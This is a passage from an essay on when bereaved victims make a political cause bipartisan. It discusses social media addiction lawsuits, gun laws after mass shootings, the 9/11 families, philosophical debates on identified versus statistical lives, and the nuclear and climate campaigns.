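A jury in Los Angeles had found against Meta and YouTube the day before. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley or K.G.M., said she had used YouTube from the age of six and become addicted to social media as a child. Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from liability for what users post, so her lawyers challenged the platforms' design instead. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), they criticized endless feeds, constant notifications and filters that alter faces, and compared the result to a "digital casino."

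The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%. Kaley had to prove only that the platforms were a "substantial factor" in causing her depression, not its sole cause. California required nine of the twelve jurors to agree, and two consistently dissented, as Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction*.

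The companies blamed the child's home rather than the child, citing records of emotional and physical abuse there and the absence of social media from her therapist's notes. Most jurors were unconvinced, perhaps because they had also seen internal documents about attracting children below Instagram's minimum age. Sympathy may have helped, but the foreman told reporters that the jury had tried to set emotion aside, and the documents would have been damaging whoever the plaintiff was.

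Bereaved parents watched from the public seats. Lori Schott, whose 18-year-old daughter Annalee died by suicide, blames social media for worsening Annalee's depression. She told reporters that the verdict was more a validation than a victory, and that Congress still had to pass "laws that protect kids."

The verdict is not final. YouTube argued that the lawsuit really targeted speech, according to *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026). ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the judge refused a new trial in June and both companies appealed in July. About 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending when the jury decided this one.

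A larger result came on 26 August 2026, when Meta settled with what ABC7 Los Angeles' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) calls a bipartisan coalition of 52 attorneys general. Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion, verify ages and give teenagers a default limit of two hours a day. The settlement went further on age checks than either bill in Congress, but it imposes no duty of care and binds only Meta, for ten years. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union complained to Roll Call that the states were getting through a settlement what they could not get through legislation. Supporters of the parents could see that as an advantage, since a lawsuit does not need a majority in the House.

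Congress was still looking for something it could pass in November. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Durbin, a Democrat, had attached a narrower measure to the annual defence bill. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that the measure would let victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. The two senators also introduced a bill to stop companies from forcing such cases into private arbitration, as Hawley said the gaming platform Roblox does. Roblox replied that its position on arbitration did not reflect its safety record. But arbitration would mean that families told their stories in private, where voters and legislators could not hear them.

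## When victims do not keep a cause bipartisan

Bereaved parents can also tell their stories publicly and still lose. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 first graders and six educators at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. The children were blameless, and nobody defended the killer. Such victims were not enough to make gun control a bipartisan cause the following spring.

### Newtown's parents in the Senate

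The parents lobbied for a bill that extended background checks to gun shows and online sales. Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, had written the bill, which CT Mirror (2013) called "relatively modest." *Obama Takes Senate to Task for Failed Gun Control Measure* (Zeleny, Miller and colleagues, 2013) reported that it won 54 votes to 46 on 17 April 2013, six short of the 60 it needed. Only four of the 45 Republican senators supported it. The White House said that 90% of Americans favoured wider checks, but the National Rifle Association (NRA) had told senators that it would keep track of their votes.

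The parents' standing affected how senators behaved. According to the Sun Journal, some admitted they had not wanted to meet the parents, or had found it hard to look at the photographs the parents carried. Senator Rand Paul complained that President Obama had in some cases used the families as "props", a criticism of Obama and only indirectly of the families. Others criticised the remedy. The killer had taken guns his mother had bought legally, and WORLD's *Background-check bill dead on arrival* quotes Senator Chuck Grassley as concluding that wider checks "would not have prevented Newtown."

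Mark Barden, whose seven-year-old son Daniel died at the school, conceded that the bill would not have saved Daniel but said it would have saved other people, the Press Herald reports. He was asking senators to protect statistical victims because of an identified one, and they could grieve for Daniel and still vote no. Megan Kanka's parents had an easier case because they could say their law might have saved Megan.

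Some people attacked the Sandy Hook families by denying that anyone had died. Alex Jones, a broadcaster and conspiracy theorist, told his audience that "crisis actors" had staged the shooting to win more gun control. According to the Associated Press' *What to know about Alex Jones' Texas court win* (2026), relatives testified that his followers threatened them with death and rape and harassed them in person. Jones later conceded under oath that the shooting had happened. The families have not yet collected any of the $1.25 billion he owes under a Connecticut judgment, or the roughly $6 million he owes in Texas, where an appeals court threw out most of a much larger award in August 2026.

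Personal experience may earn respect because it is hard to doubt, but Jones's followers doubted the parents' experience. Perhaps they needed to, because accepting that the children were dead would have made it much harder to threaten the parents, but this is a guess.

### What legislatures did after mass shootings

Newtown could have been an unlucky case. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) covers 25 years of state laws, up to 2014. It found that a mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in that state's legislature by about 15% over the next year. Legislators paid far more attention to these victims than to those of ordinary gun homicides, introducing dozens of times as many bills in response to each death.

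The laws that passed after mass shootings depended on which party controlled the legislature. Luca and colleagues found that the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting where Republicans were in control, and did not change significantly where Democrats were. Many Republican legislators think an armed teacher could stop a gunman, so they may see a law that arms teachers as a response to the same deaths.

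Tennessee followed this pattern even though the mothers who asked for stricter laws were Republicans. In March 2023 an attacker killed three nine-year-olds and three adults at the Covenant School, a private Christian school in Nashville. Mary Joyce and Melissa Alexander, whose children survived, were lifelong Republicans, and Alexander owned a gun. They wanted background checks, safe storage and a "red flag" law, which lets officers temporarily take guns from people judged dangerous. In a Vanderbilt University poll, 75% of Tennesseans favoured red flag laws. Joyce told The 19th (2024) that legislators had seemingly productive private conversations with the parents, then voted against them. The legislature later allowed school employees to carry guns.

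A friendly meeting followed by a no vote is consistent with the experiments on standing. In those experiments, personal experience earned respect even in face-to-face arguments about guns. But people can respect a speaker without agreeing, and Kubin and colleagues note that moral convictions are extremely difficult to change.

Some legislators were rude even in public. The Los Angeles Times' *Families upended by school shootings share trauma* (2023) describes a hearing at which a Tennessee Republican, Chris Todd, suggested that without a gun the attacker "probably would have driven over those kids." Some of the parents left in tears. Jeremy Faison, who chaired the House Republicans, said many members' constituents had asked them to do nothing. Most seats in Tennessee are decided in the Republican primary, where few people vote and angry gun owners can matter more than sympathetic television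 viewers. Fear of looking cruel can protect bereaved parents only when legislators need the votes of the people who would be shocked.

By contrast, Florida's Republican legislature tightened gun laws within three weeks of the 2018 shooting that killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland. It raised the minimum age for buying a gun to 21, imposed a three-day waiting period and passed a red flag law. Parents had pleaded for action, including Max Schachter, who lost his 14-year-old son Alex and told a committee that he was willing to compromise. The package also let some school staff carry guns, so each side got something. The reason Florida acted and Tennessee did not is unclear. Florida was then a closely contested state in an election year, which fits the explanation based on primaries, but two states are too few to confirm it.

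The Parkland families did not stay united either. Andrew Pollack, whose daughter Meadow died, blamed the school district's lenient discipline and spoke at the 2020 Republican convention, while other bereaved fathers campaigned for gun control. The Florida House voted in 2023, 2024 and 2025 to lower the age limit back to 18, but the Senate did not agree.

Congress finally passed a gun law in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. It tightened checks on young buyers, kept guns from more domestic abusers and paid for mental health care and school security. Fortune (2022) reports votes of 65 to 33 in the Senate, with 15 Republicans in favour, and 234 to 193 in the House. Roll Call's *House clears bipartisan gun violence reduction measure* (2022) counts 14 House Republicans in favour. Every House Democrat supported the bill, so all the votes against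 it came from Republicans, and 7% of the Republicans who voted backed it. By comparison, about half the House Democrats supported the HALT Fentanyl Act, the most divisive of the opioid laws.

Researchers disagree about how mass shootings affect public opinion. In Tufts Now's *Why Mass Shootings Don't Lead to Gun Control* (2019), Brian Schaffner says he and David Barney found that among people living near a mass shooting, Democrats became more supportive of strict gun laws and Republicans became more opposed. He thinks each shooting starts a fierce debate in which voters follow their own party's politicians. Newman and Hartman had earlier found that people near a shooting become more supportive whatever their party, and they stood by that conclusion after re-analysing the data. Like Schaffner, Yousaf (2021) found in *Sticking to One's Guns* that mass shootings widened the gap between the parties,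 among both voters and politicians. They also made gun policy more salient. Republicans lost 1.7 percentage points of the vote in the counties where shootings happened, so ignoring the victims lost them some votes, but too few to worry most incumbents.

### September 11 widows and Cindy Sheehan

The relatives of people killed on September 11, 2001 at first had nearly universal sympathy. Four widows from New Jersey, whom reporters called the "Jersey Girls", led a campaign for an independent inquiry into why the government had failed to prevent the attacks. President George W. Bush initially opposed it, but in November 2002 he signed a law creating the 9/11 Commission. Good Authority's *The 9/11 attacks made the victims’ families and neighbors more politically active* (2016) credits the families with an important part in creating the commission.

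The widows became more controversial when they took a side in an election. Kristen Breitweiser, who had voted for Bush in 2000, campaigned for his Democratic opponent, John Kerry, in 2004. The Republicans had their own bereaved speakers that year, including Debra Burlingame, whose brother captained the plane that hijackers flew into the Pentagon. In her book *Godless* (2006), the conservative writer Ann Coulter accused the widows of enjoying their husbands' deaths. She also argued that Democrats deliberately chose grieving messengers because nobody was allowed to answer them. Some prominent Republicans condemned her remarks about the widows, but the book was a bestseller. Attacking a widow is much riskier for a politician who needs undecided voters than for an author who sells books to one side.

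The best-known widows, who moved towards the Democrats, were also unrepresentative of the families, who as a group moved slightly towards the Republicans. Hersh (2013) matched victims to public voting records and compared their relatives and neighbours with similar people who had lost nobody. He found 1,181 of the victims on New York's voter rolls, according to the news report *Yale Study Finds 9/11 Kin More Political*. Relatives became two to four percentage points more likely to vote in nearly every general election from 2002 to 2012. Those who had not been Republicans became three points more likely than similar people to register as Republicans.

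The households bereaved by opioids that Kaufman and Hersh studied voted less, not more, so bereavement evidently has no fixed political effect. People may be more likely to vote in response to a death caused by a public attack on their country than to one caused by an illness that many of their neighbours regard as shameful.

Cindy Sheehan's son Casey, a 24-year-old soldier, died in Baghdad in April 2004, in a war that a Republican president, George W. Bush, had decided to start. In August 2005 she camped near Bush's ranch in Crawford, Texas, and demanded that he meet her and explain what Casey had died for. The *New York Times* columnist Maureen Dowd wrote that the moral authority of parents who bury children killed in Iraq "is absolute."

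Other bereaved parents disagreed with Sheehan. Gary Qualls, whose son had died in Fallujah, removed a cross with his son's name from the protesters' memorial, and families who supported the war drove to Crawford on a tour called "You Don't Speak for Me, Cindy". If bereavement gave parents absolute authority, Sheehan and Qualls would both have had it, yet they wanted opposite things. Bush said that he sympathised with Sheehan and that she had every right to her opinion, but that leaving Iraq would be a mistake. Conservative broadcasters were much less restrained. In 2007 Sheehan gave up campaigning for a time, complaining that the left had praised her while she criticised Republicans and turned on her when she criticised Democrats too.

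### Families of people killed by unauthorised immigrants

Relatives of people killed by unauthorised immigrants have suffered the same kind of loss, but most of the politicians who put them forward are Republicans. Donald Trump brought several of them to his rallies and to the 2016 Republican convention as "Angel Families". Democrats rarely attacked the families, but answered these relatives of identified victims with an argument about statistical ones, that immigrants commit crimes at lower rates than people born in the United States.

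Victims' relatives have sometimes objected to how politicians used a death. After a farm worker from Mexico killed Mollie Tibbetts, a 20-year-old student in Iowa, in 2018, her father wrote a newspaper article asking politicians not to use her to promote views that she had considered racist. In February 2024, a Venezuelan man killed Laken Riley, a nursing student in Georgia. Her father told NBC News that politicians were using her name to get votes, while her mother and stepfather supported a bill named after her. Any campaign can draw on sympathy for a victim by using her name, but it needs her relatives' support to draw on their moral authority.

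The Laken Riley Act requires the authorities to detain unauthorised immigrants charged with offences such as theft, as Riley's killer had been before the murder. It passed in January 2025 with support from 12 of the 47 Democratic senators and 46 of the 202 House Democrats who voted. That is about a quarter of Democrats in each chamber, compared with the 30% of Senate Republicans and 7% of House Republicans who backed the 2022 gun law. Immigration had hurt the Democrats badly in the election two months earlier, and fear of losing again may explain more of their votes than sympathy for Riley does.

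### What separates these cases from the successes

The number of deaths does not explain the difference. By the CDC's count, guns killed 48,204 Americans in 2022, more than half of them by suicide. That is

48,204 ÷ 435 ≈ 111 deaths per congressional district,

almost the same as the figure for opioids in 2017. Gun suicides are more common in rural areas, which mostly elect Republicans, and many gun homicides happen in Democratic cities, so members of both parties have bereaved constituents.

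Four other conditions seem more likely to keep a cause bipartisan: the remedy threatens neither party's core identity or organised supporters, people agree on what caused the harm, the culprit belongs to neither side, and the remedy is modest. The table includes one more case, a 2016 law that allowed the September 11 families to sue Saudi Arabia.

| Cause | No party's base threatened | Cause agreed | Culprit on neither side | Modest remedy | Bipartisan |
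|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk driving | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Opioid treatment | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex offender registers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suing Saudi Arabia, 2016 | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Background checks, 2013 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leaving Iraq, 2005 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Laken Riley Act, 2025 | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |

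The modesty of the remedy is the factor that least distinguishes the successes from the failures. The background-check bill was modest and failed, while Congress almost unanimously supported registers that can list an offender for life.

Agreement about what caused the deaths helps, because people who disagree about why children died will want different laws. But it does not seem essential. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that the Saudi government as an institution had funded al-Qaeda, and Obama vetoed the 2016 bill allowing 9/11 families to sue Saudi Arabia, partly because other countries might let their citizens sue Americans in return. Congress overrode him by 97 to 1 in the Senate and 348 to 77 in the House. The families who had divided over Bush and Kerry could still unite both parties against a foreign government that had few supporters among American voters.

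The condition about the culprit is misleading as stated. Neither the Newtown killer nor Laken Riley's belonged to either side. The politics depend on who bears the burden of the remedy. MADD's laws fell mainly on drunk drivers, whom nobody represented. Background checks would have fallen on millions of law-abiding gun owners, and harsher detention rules fall on immigrants who have killed no one. Restated in terms of burdens, the condition is almost the same as the first, that the remedy must not threaten either party's supporters.

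That first condition fits every row, but it is easy to apply in hindsight, by inferring that a party's base felt threatened because the party voted no. Checking the political situation before the victims appeared avoids this. The NRA was grading legislators on their votes long before 2012, and the parties already disagreed about Iraq when Sheehan reached Crawford. In 1980 drunk drivers had no such organisation in either party. The condition passes that check, but the test is weak because the seven cases were chosen with their outcomes known.

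The Kids Online Safety Act is a useful test of the conditions because they were drawn from other cases. Neither party's voters are loyal to Meta, and the bill won 91 votes in the Senate, as expected, but it stalled in the House. Avoiding a threat to either party's base may therefore be enough to win agreement in principle, but a rich opponent and a real dispute over free speech can still keep a bill from becoming law.

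### Salience and narrower laws

Defenders of the victim-based explanation can reply that victims put an issue on the agenda and win the measures that are achievable, even if they don't bring agreement on everything. Many of the Newtown families had helped to pass a bipartisan gun law in Connecticut two weeks before they lost in the US Senate, and the 2022 federal gun law would probably not have passed without the Uvalde shooting. Victims also leave organisations behind. Poliquin told the UCLA Anderson Review that he expected campaigners for stricter laws to be better informed and readier with specific proposals each time guns were in the news.

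This is a fair reply, but extra attention can also help the other side. Yousaf suggests that making an issue more prominent may itself polarise the electorate. After a child's death, parties that have not yet taken positions may compete to do more, while parties that already have positions each demand more of what they wanted before. The UCLA Anderson Review also reports that more than 400 towns and cities in 20 states had passed resolutions opposing the enforcement of new gun laws.

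Some safety laws pass without a campaign by bereaved families. In 1991 Congress required air bags in all new cars after years of pressure from insurers and safety experts, without a movement of bereaved parents like MADD. Megan's Law is harder to imagine without Megan, because the crime was so rare that few legislators would otherwise have had a reason to think about it. Victims may well be necessary for causes like that one and helpful for others. But even the parents of the 20 six- and seven-year-olds murdered at Sandy Hook were not enough when the proposed remedy, gun control, threatened one party's organised supporters.

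## Why a future catastrophe has no victims to speak, and how nuclear and climate campaigns responded

The Sandy Hook parents lost the vote, but every senator who opposed them knew who they were. When a catastrophe has not happened, nobody can bring photographs of its victims to a hearing. Campaigners against nuclear war and climate change faced a version of this problem decades ago, and partly got around it by finding people who had suffered something close to the harm they feared.

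### Four obstacles

A future catastrophe has four disadvantages as a political cause. Nobody has suffered from it yet, the people saved by prevention never learn that they were saved, the danger threatens everyone at once, and in the worst case nobody survives to describe it.

The earlier comparison between two hazards to a city of one million also works for a country of 330 million, about the population of the United States. A 1% chance of killing everyone this year has an expected toll of 3.3 million deaths, the same as a hazard certain to kill 3.3 million people scattered at random.

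| | One catastrophe | Scattered deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 1% | 1% |
| Expected deaths | 3.3 million | 3.3 million |
| Chance of a year with no victims | 99% | Zero |
| Deaths per congressional district | None, or all 760,000 residents | About 7,600 |

Even if the 1% chance of catastrophe recurred every year, the country would more likely than not go 68 years without a victim.

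Now suppose a law halves both hazards, saving an expected 1.65 million lives a year in each case. Everyone can see the drop in scattered deaths in the next year's figures. But the law makes a difference to the catastrophe in only one year out of 200, and in all the others its supporters cannot show that it did anything.

A real rescue can be just as hard to recognise. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The public did not hear about this until the 1990s. If his superiors would otherwise have launched missiles, he saved millions of people, but nobody knows whether they would have, so nobody can claim to be one of the people he saved. *The normative significance of identifiability* (Żuradzki, 2018) argues that the difficulty can go deeper, because after a mass vaccination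 there may be no fact about who would otherwise have died.

The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

A danger to everyone also has no obvious constituency. MADD could recruit people who had lost a child, and opioid campaigners could recruit damaged towns, but a threat to all 330 million residents singles out no group to recruit. In *Valuing life*, the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that sympathy fails here too, because people value a life less when it is one of many in danger. His chapter with Lin on nuclear weapons, *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, opens with the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi's admission: "I am unable to multiply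 one man's suffering by a hundred million." The large donation experiments give Slovic's claim little support. The lack of a constituency is the more serious problem, although it also means that neither party can dismiss the danger as the other side's concern.

Only extinction would leave no survivors. A smaller catastrophe would leave witnesses, and although they would speak too late to save those who died, their testimony might help prevent something worse.

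### Whether favouring identified people is a mistake

If favouring identified people is irrational, campaigners could fairly ask legislators to correct for it. But if it is justified, a legislator who helps today's victims first may be right to do so, and the lack of victims weakens the campaigners' case morally as well as practically.

*Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) collects the main positions on the preference for helping identified people. Its editors say the preference leads societies to spend reactively, more on treatment than on prevention. Dan Brock, a contributor, and Daniel Wikler had argued in a debate over AIDS spending that a statistical life saved is as real as an identified one. Norman Daniels, one of the editors, thinks the preference has some moral force because it matters how concentrated a risk is. In his view, a person who will certainly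 die is worse off than any of a hundred people who each face a 1% risk, so she has a stronger claim to help. People who face a risk spread evenly over a whole population would then have the weakest claim.

Żuradzki objects that Daniels's principle can favour the wrong people. Imagine that five men are about to die and you can save only one: either Anthony, or one of the other four selected by chance. If chances of survival are a good to be shared fairly, you should give the four men a 25% chance each instead of saving Anthony for certain. That would favour the statistical victim, the opposite of what Daniels set out to defend.

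Johann Frick's argument starts from contractualism, the theory that an action is right if one can justify it to every person it affects. The theory compares people's claims one at a time and does not allow anyone to add up many weak claims to outweigh a strong one. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's example of a trapped miner, Jones, who will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 other miners, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average:

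100 × 0.02 = 2.

Frick holds that the less likely a harm is, the weaker a person's claim to be protected from it. Jones will certainly die unless he is rescued, while each of the other miners can claim only a two-percentage-point reduction in risk. None of them has as strong a claim as Jones, so we should rescue him.

Frick accepts that this can go too far. With 1,000 other miners, rescuing Jones would lead to 20 deaths on average, and he thinks that at some number like that we ought to let Jones die. He therefore adds a separate principle about the total loss of life.

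Rüger thinks the theory gives the wrong answer even without large numbers. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of them fragile. You must choose whether he shoots the person in the fragile box, who would die, or shoots at the other 25, who would survive with slight but permanent disfigurement. If you can see that Zeta is in the fragile box, then under Frick's theory you should save her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the fragile one, and each would do better on average by taking that chance than by accepting near-certain disfigurement. Under the theory, you should then let the person in the fragile box die, although only what you can see has changed.

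The philosopher Caspar Hare asked in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (2012) whether someone who gives nothing to charity can take comfort in the thought that no particular person is worse off for it. Żuradzki explains Hare's view with an example in which Alice and one of four other women will die unless you act, and you can save only Alice or the unknown woman. Saving Alice is very good for her. If you protect the other four, there may be no fact about which of them would have died, so you have only raised each woman's chance of survival from 75% to 100%, which is only quite good for each of them. Hare thinks that, other things being equal, it is better to give one person a large benefit than to spread smaller benefits among several people.

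A precaution against extinction spreads its benefits as thinly as possible, so this principle ranks it below rescuing identified people. But Hare (2016), in *Should we wish well to all?*, also argues that we should do whatever is best for everybody in expectation. His reasoning is that it is fine to act in one person's expected interests, and acting towards a group can consist of many such acts towards individuals. Frick reasons similarly about a vaccine that gives every child better prospects than the alternative. Both philosophers therefore support a precaution against a shared catastrophe if its expected benefits to each person outweigh its burdens on them. Their preference for identified people matters only when the precaution uses money or attention that some identified person needs.

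Curran (2025) considers that conflict in *Longtermism and aggregation*. A philanthropist called Arthur can pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. Or he can fund AI security research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment.

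Curran argues that Arthur should treat the patients if, like many contractualists, he refuses to let many weak claims outweigh a strong one. Reducing the AI risk instead would raise each of the 100 million people's chance of survival by only 1 in 2 million. If their risks were independent, like those of drivers, Arthur could tell the ten patients that he was letting them die to save about 50 others. But with the AI risk, either everyone in the country dies or nobody does, and Arthur is almost certain that helping the patients will cause no deaths.

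Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, gives priority to people we know to exist over victims who may not exist, which again favours the ten patients. Tomi Francis argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to very many people, even if a few people are then certain to suffer the same harm. Stefánsson, in *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, thinks an extra chance of survival matters most to people who have little chance, which favours the trapped miner. He also suggests that the value of an extra chance may rise again when someone is almost certain to survive. In that case, removing the last small risk to a whole population would matter more than his main argument implies.

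Curran's case seems to me to depend mainly on the size of the reduction in risk, and campaigners could use her supporting test against her. In the test, Harry sees a child choking across a road, and it would be wrong for him to refuse to cross because of a tiny risk that a car will kill him. Curran concludes that tiny risks cannot compete with near-certain deaths. But a law that cut the risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% would reduce each person's risk by 1 in 200, and few people would blame Harry for refusing to cross a road that killed one pedestrian in 200. This doesn't prove that people's claims to such a reduction can be added together, but it removes Curran's main reason for ignoring them.

 

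Most proposals for preventing a catastrophe would cost money, delay a product or restrict a company, not require anyone to abandon ten patients. Nobody has as strong a claim against those burdens as Jones has against being left in the mine. Curran also sets aside self-interest, which gives decision-makers a reason to act whenever they are at risk themselves. Legislators may therefore be right to favour identified victims when they must choose whose lives to save, but that gives them little excuse for neglecting a danger to all their voters.

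### Nuclear weapons: survivors, downwinders and a film

Nuclear campaigners had witnesses from the start. The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed well over 100,000 people but left hundreds of thousands of survivors, known in Japan as hibakusha. Setsuko Thurlow, who was 13 when Hiroshima was destroyed, spent decades describing the bombing to audiences abroad. She and other survivors campaigned for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 countries adopted in 2017. The survivors' national organisation, Nihon Hidankyo, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024.

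These survivors warned of a kind of harm they had already suffered, so nobody could call it science fiction. The Nobel committee credited them with helping to make the use of nuclear weapons morally unacceptable. That is plausible, but their influence is hard to separate from the effect of the fear of retaliation. No country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty, and no member of Congress had many hibakusha as constituents.

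Nuclear weapons tests exposed American children to fallout. From 1958, volunteers in St. Louis collected hundreds of thousands of baby teeth, in which scientists measured rising levels of radioactive strontium. The children were mostly healthy, so the teeth were evidence of exposure but not yet of injury. In a televised address in July 1963, President John F. Kennedy acknowledged that the number of future cancers might seem statistically small, but said "it is not a statistical issue." The Senate voted 80 to 19 to approve a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, with 25 of the 33 voting Republicans in favor.

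The Cuban missile crisis the previous autumn had also frightened both governments into negotiating. But the treaty's remedy closely matched the harm to the children. It moved tests underground, which greatly reduced fallout, and left both countries free to build more weapons.

The people who lived downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests won something narrower still. The government set off about 100 nuclear explosions above ground there between 1951 and 1962, and families in Utah, Nevada and Arizona later blamed the tests for leukaemia and other cancers. In 1984 a federal judge ruled for ten of 24 representative plaintiffs, but an appeals court overturned the decision because the government was immune from suit. Two Utah legislators, the Republican senator Orrin Hatch and the Democratic representative Wayne Owens, championed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, which offered downwinders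 an apology and $50,000 each.

Congress also got around the problem that had silenced the families of people who died without air bags. No doctor could say which cancers the fallout had caused, so the law required claimants to show only that they had lived in a listed county at the relevant time and developed a listed disease. In effect, Congress recognised the whole group as victims because it could not identify which members had been harmed.

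The law's expansion shows how a bipartisan cause can pass on a partisan vote. In March 2024 the Senate approved a wider programme by 69 votes to 30, but House leaders never held a vote, and the old programme lapsed that June. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, where nuclear waste has contaminated some communities, then secured a version of the expansion in President Trump's tax and spending law of July 2025, which no Democrat supported. The expansion raised downwinders' payments to $100,000 and extended coverage to people in New Mexico who had lived near the first atomic test, 80 years earlier.

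None of these victims had lived through a nuclear war between superpowers, so campaigners had to use fiction to show what one would be like. *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, drew about 100 million American viewers in November 1983. President Reagan, who had watched it before it aired, wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed." Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union eliminating a whole class of nuclear missiles.

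The film's influence is easy to exaggerate. Reagan also took it as a reason to maintain a deterrent, and the treaty depended heavily on a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. William Adams and colleagues compared surveys from before and after the broadcast and found little change in opinion. The movement had also started before the film, with up to a million people marching in New York in June 1982 to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons.

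Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) take a more favourable view of the film in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper on communicating AI risk, but doubt that an AI equivalent would work as well. People engage more readily with a danger they can connect to their own experience. On this account, the film's imagined victims were credible because viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. A machine takeover has no such precedent.

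### Climate change: young plaintiffs and disaster survivors

Climate campaigners first became famous through a messenger who represented future victims. Greta Thunberg was 15 when she began her protest outside the Swedish parliament in 2018, and Waging Nonviolence credits her with inspiring millions of students to strike. She had not lost a home or a relative, but she argued that her generation would have to live with the damage.

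That claim gave Thunberg an audience but little protection. In December 2019 President Trump mocked her on Twitter and told her to work on her anger. Republican politicians had condemned Ann Coulter for attacking the September 11 widows, but ridiculing Thunberg did Trump no obvious harm. The widows' husbands had already died, whereas Thunberg's critics could say that adults had frightened her about something that might never happen.

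Young people who sued over climate change had to show a more definite injury. American federal courts hear a case only from plaintiffs with standing, meaning they have suffered a particular injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Juliana v. United States*, which 21 young people filed in 2015, some plaintiffs said they had already suffered part of the harm they feared. One said that water scarcity had forced her to leave her home on the Navajo reservation, and another said that floods had repeatedly driven him from his.

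An appeals court accepted in 2020 that such injuries were real and personal, but ruled two to one that no court could order the energy plan the plaintiffs wanted, which would have affected the entire economy. The case ended in March 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

The 16 plaintiffs in *Held v. Montana* asked for less and won. Montana's constitution guarantees a clean and healthful environment, but a state law barred officials from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects. Rikki Held, the oldest plaintiff, described drought, fire and floods on her family's ranch. A judge struck down the restriction in 2023, and the state's supreme court upheld the ruling 6–1 in December 2024. The courts did not order Montana to cut its emissions, and in 2025 its Republican legislature rewrote the review law to limit the ruling's effect.

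Climate campaigns can now point to bereaved relatives too. Misti Leon's mother, Juliana, died in her car in Seattle during the extreme heat of June 2021, and in 2025 Leon sued several oil companies for wrongful death. Scientists had calculated that such a heatwave would have been virtually impossible without climate change. Leon therefore has stronger evidence of what caused the death than most downwinders had, although the companies can still dispute their share of the blame.

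Disasters have not brought the parties together, however. Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger found in 2020 that living within a few miles of a recent wildfire raised Californians' support for environmental ballot measures by about five or six percentage points, but nearly all of the increase was in Democratic areas. The largest American climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, passed with no Republican votes. Restricting fossil fuels threatens workers, companies and voters that Republicans depend on, just as background checks threatened gun owners. A ban on atmospheric nuclear tests threatened no comparable group.

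### Focusing events

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how disasters change what legislatures discuss. In *After Disaster* (1997) and related work, he defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and affects a particular place or group. It must also become known to officials and the public at almost the same time, which gives officials little chance to play it down first.

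This definition does not require anyone to die. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody, but it showed that a much worse accident was possible and led to stricter regulation. An AI incident could qualify in the same way.

Bipartisan action does not need a grieving parent either. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, but in August 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act by 99 to 0 in the Senate and 360 to 0 in the House. The best-known victims were seabirds and otters. The culprit was obvious, the pictures were shocking, and legislators already had bills to work from.

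Birkland found that such preparation mattered. Earthquakes tended to prompt discussion of how to reduce future damage, because seismologists and engineers were organised and had proposals ready. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, so Congress mainly discussed relief. After nuclear accidents, the industry and its critics, both organised, fought over what the accident meant. Waging Nonviolence similarly observes that trigger events mostly amplify movements that already exist. A campaign that decides what it wants only after a disaster will probably be too late to use it.

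### COVID-19

COVID-19 had killed about 1.2 million Americans by 2024. That is

1,200,000 ÷ 435 ≈ 2,760 deaths per congressional district,

about 25 times the number that opioids killed in 2017. If the number of bereaved constituents determined what legislators did, Congress would have made preparation for the next pandemic a lasting priority.

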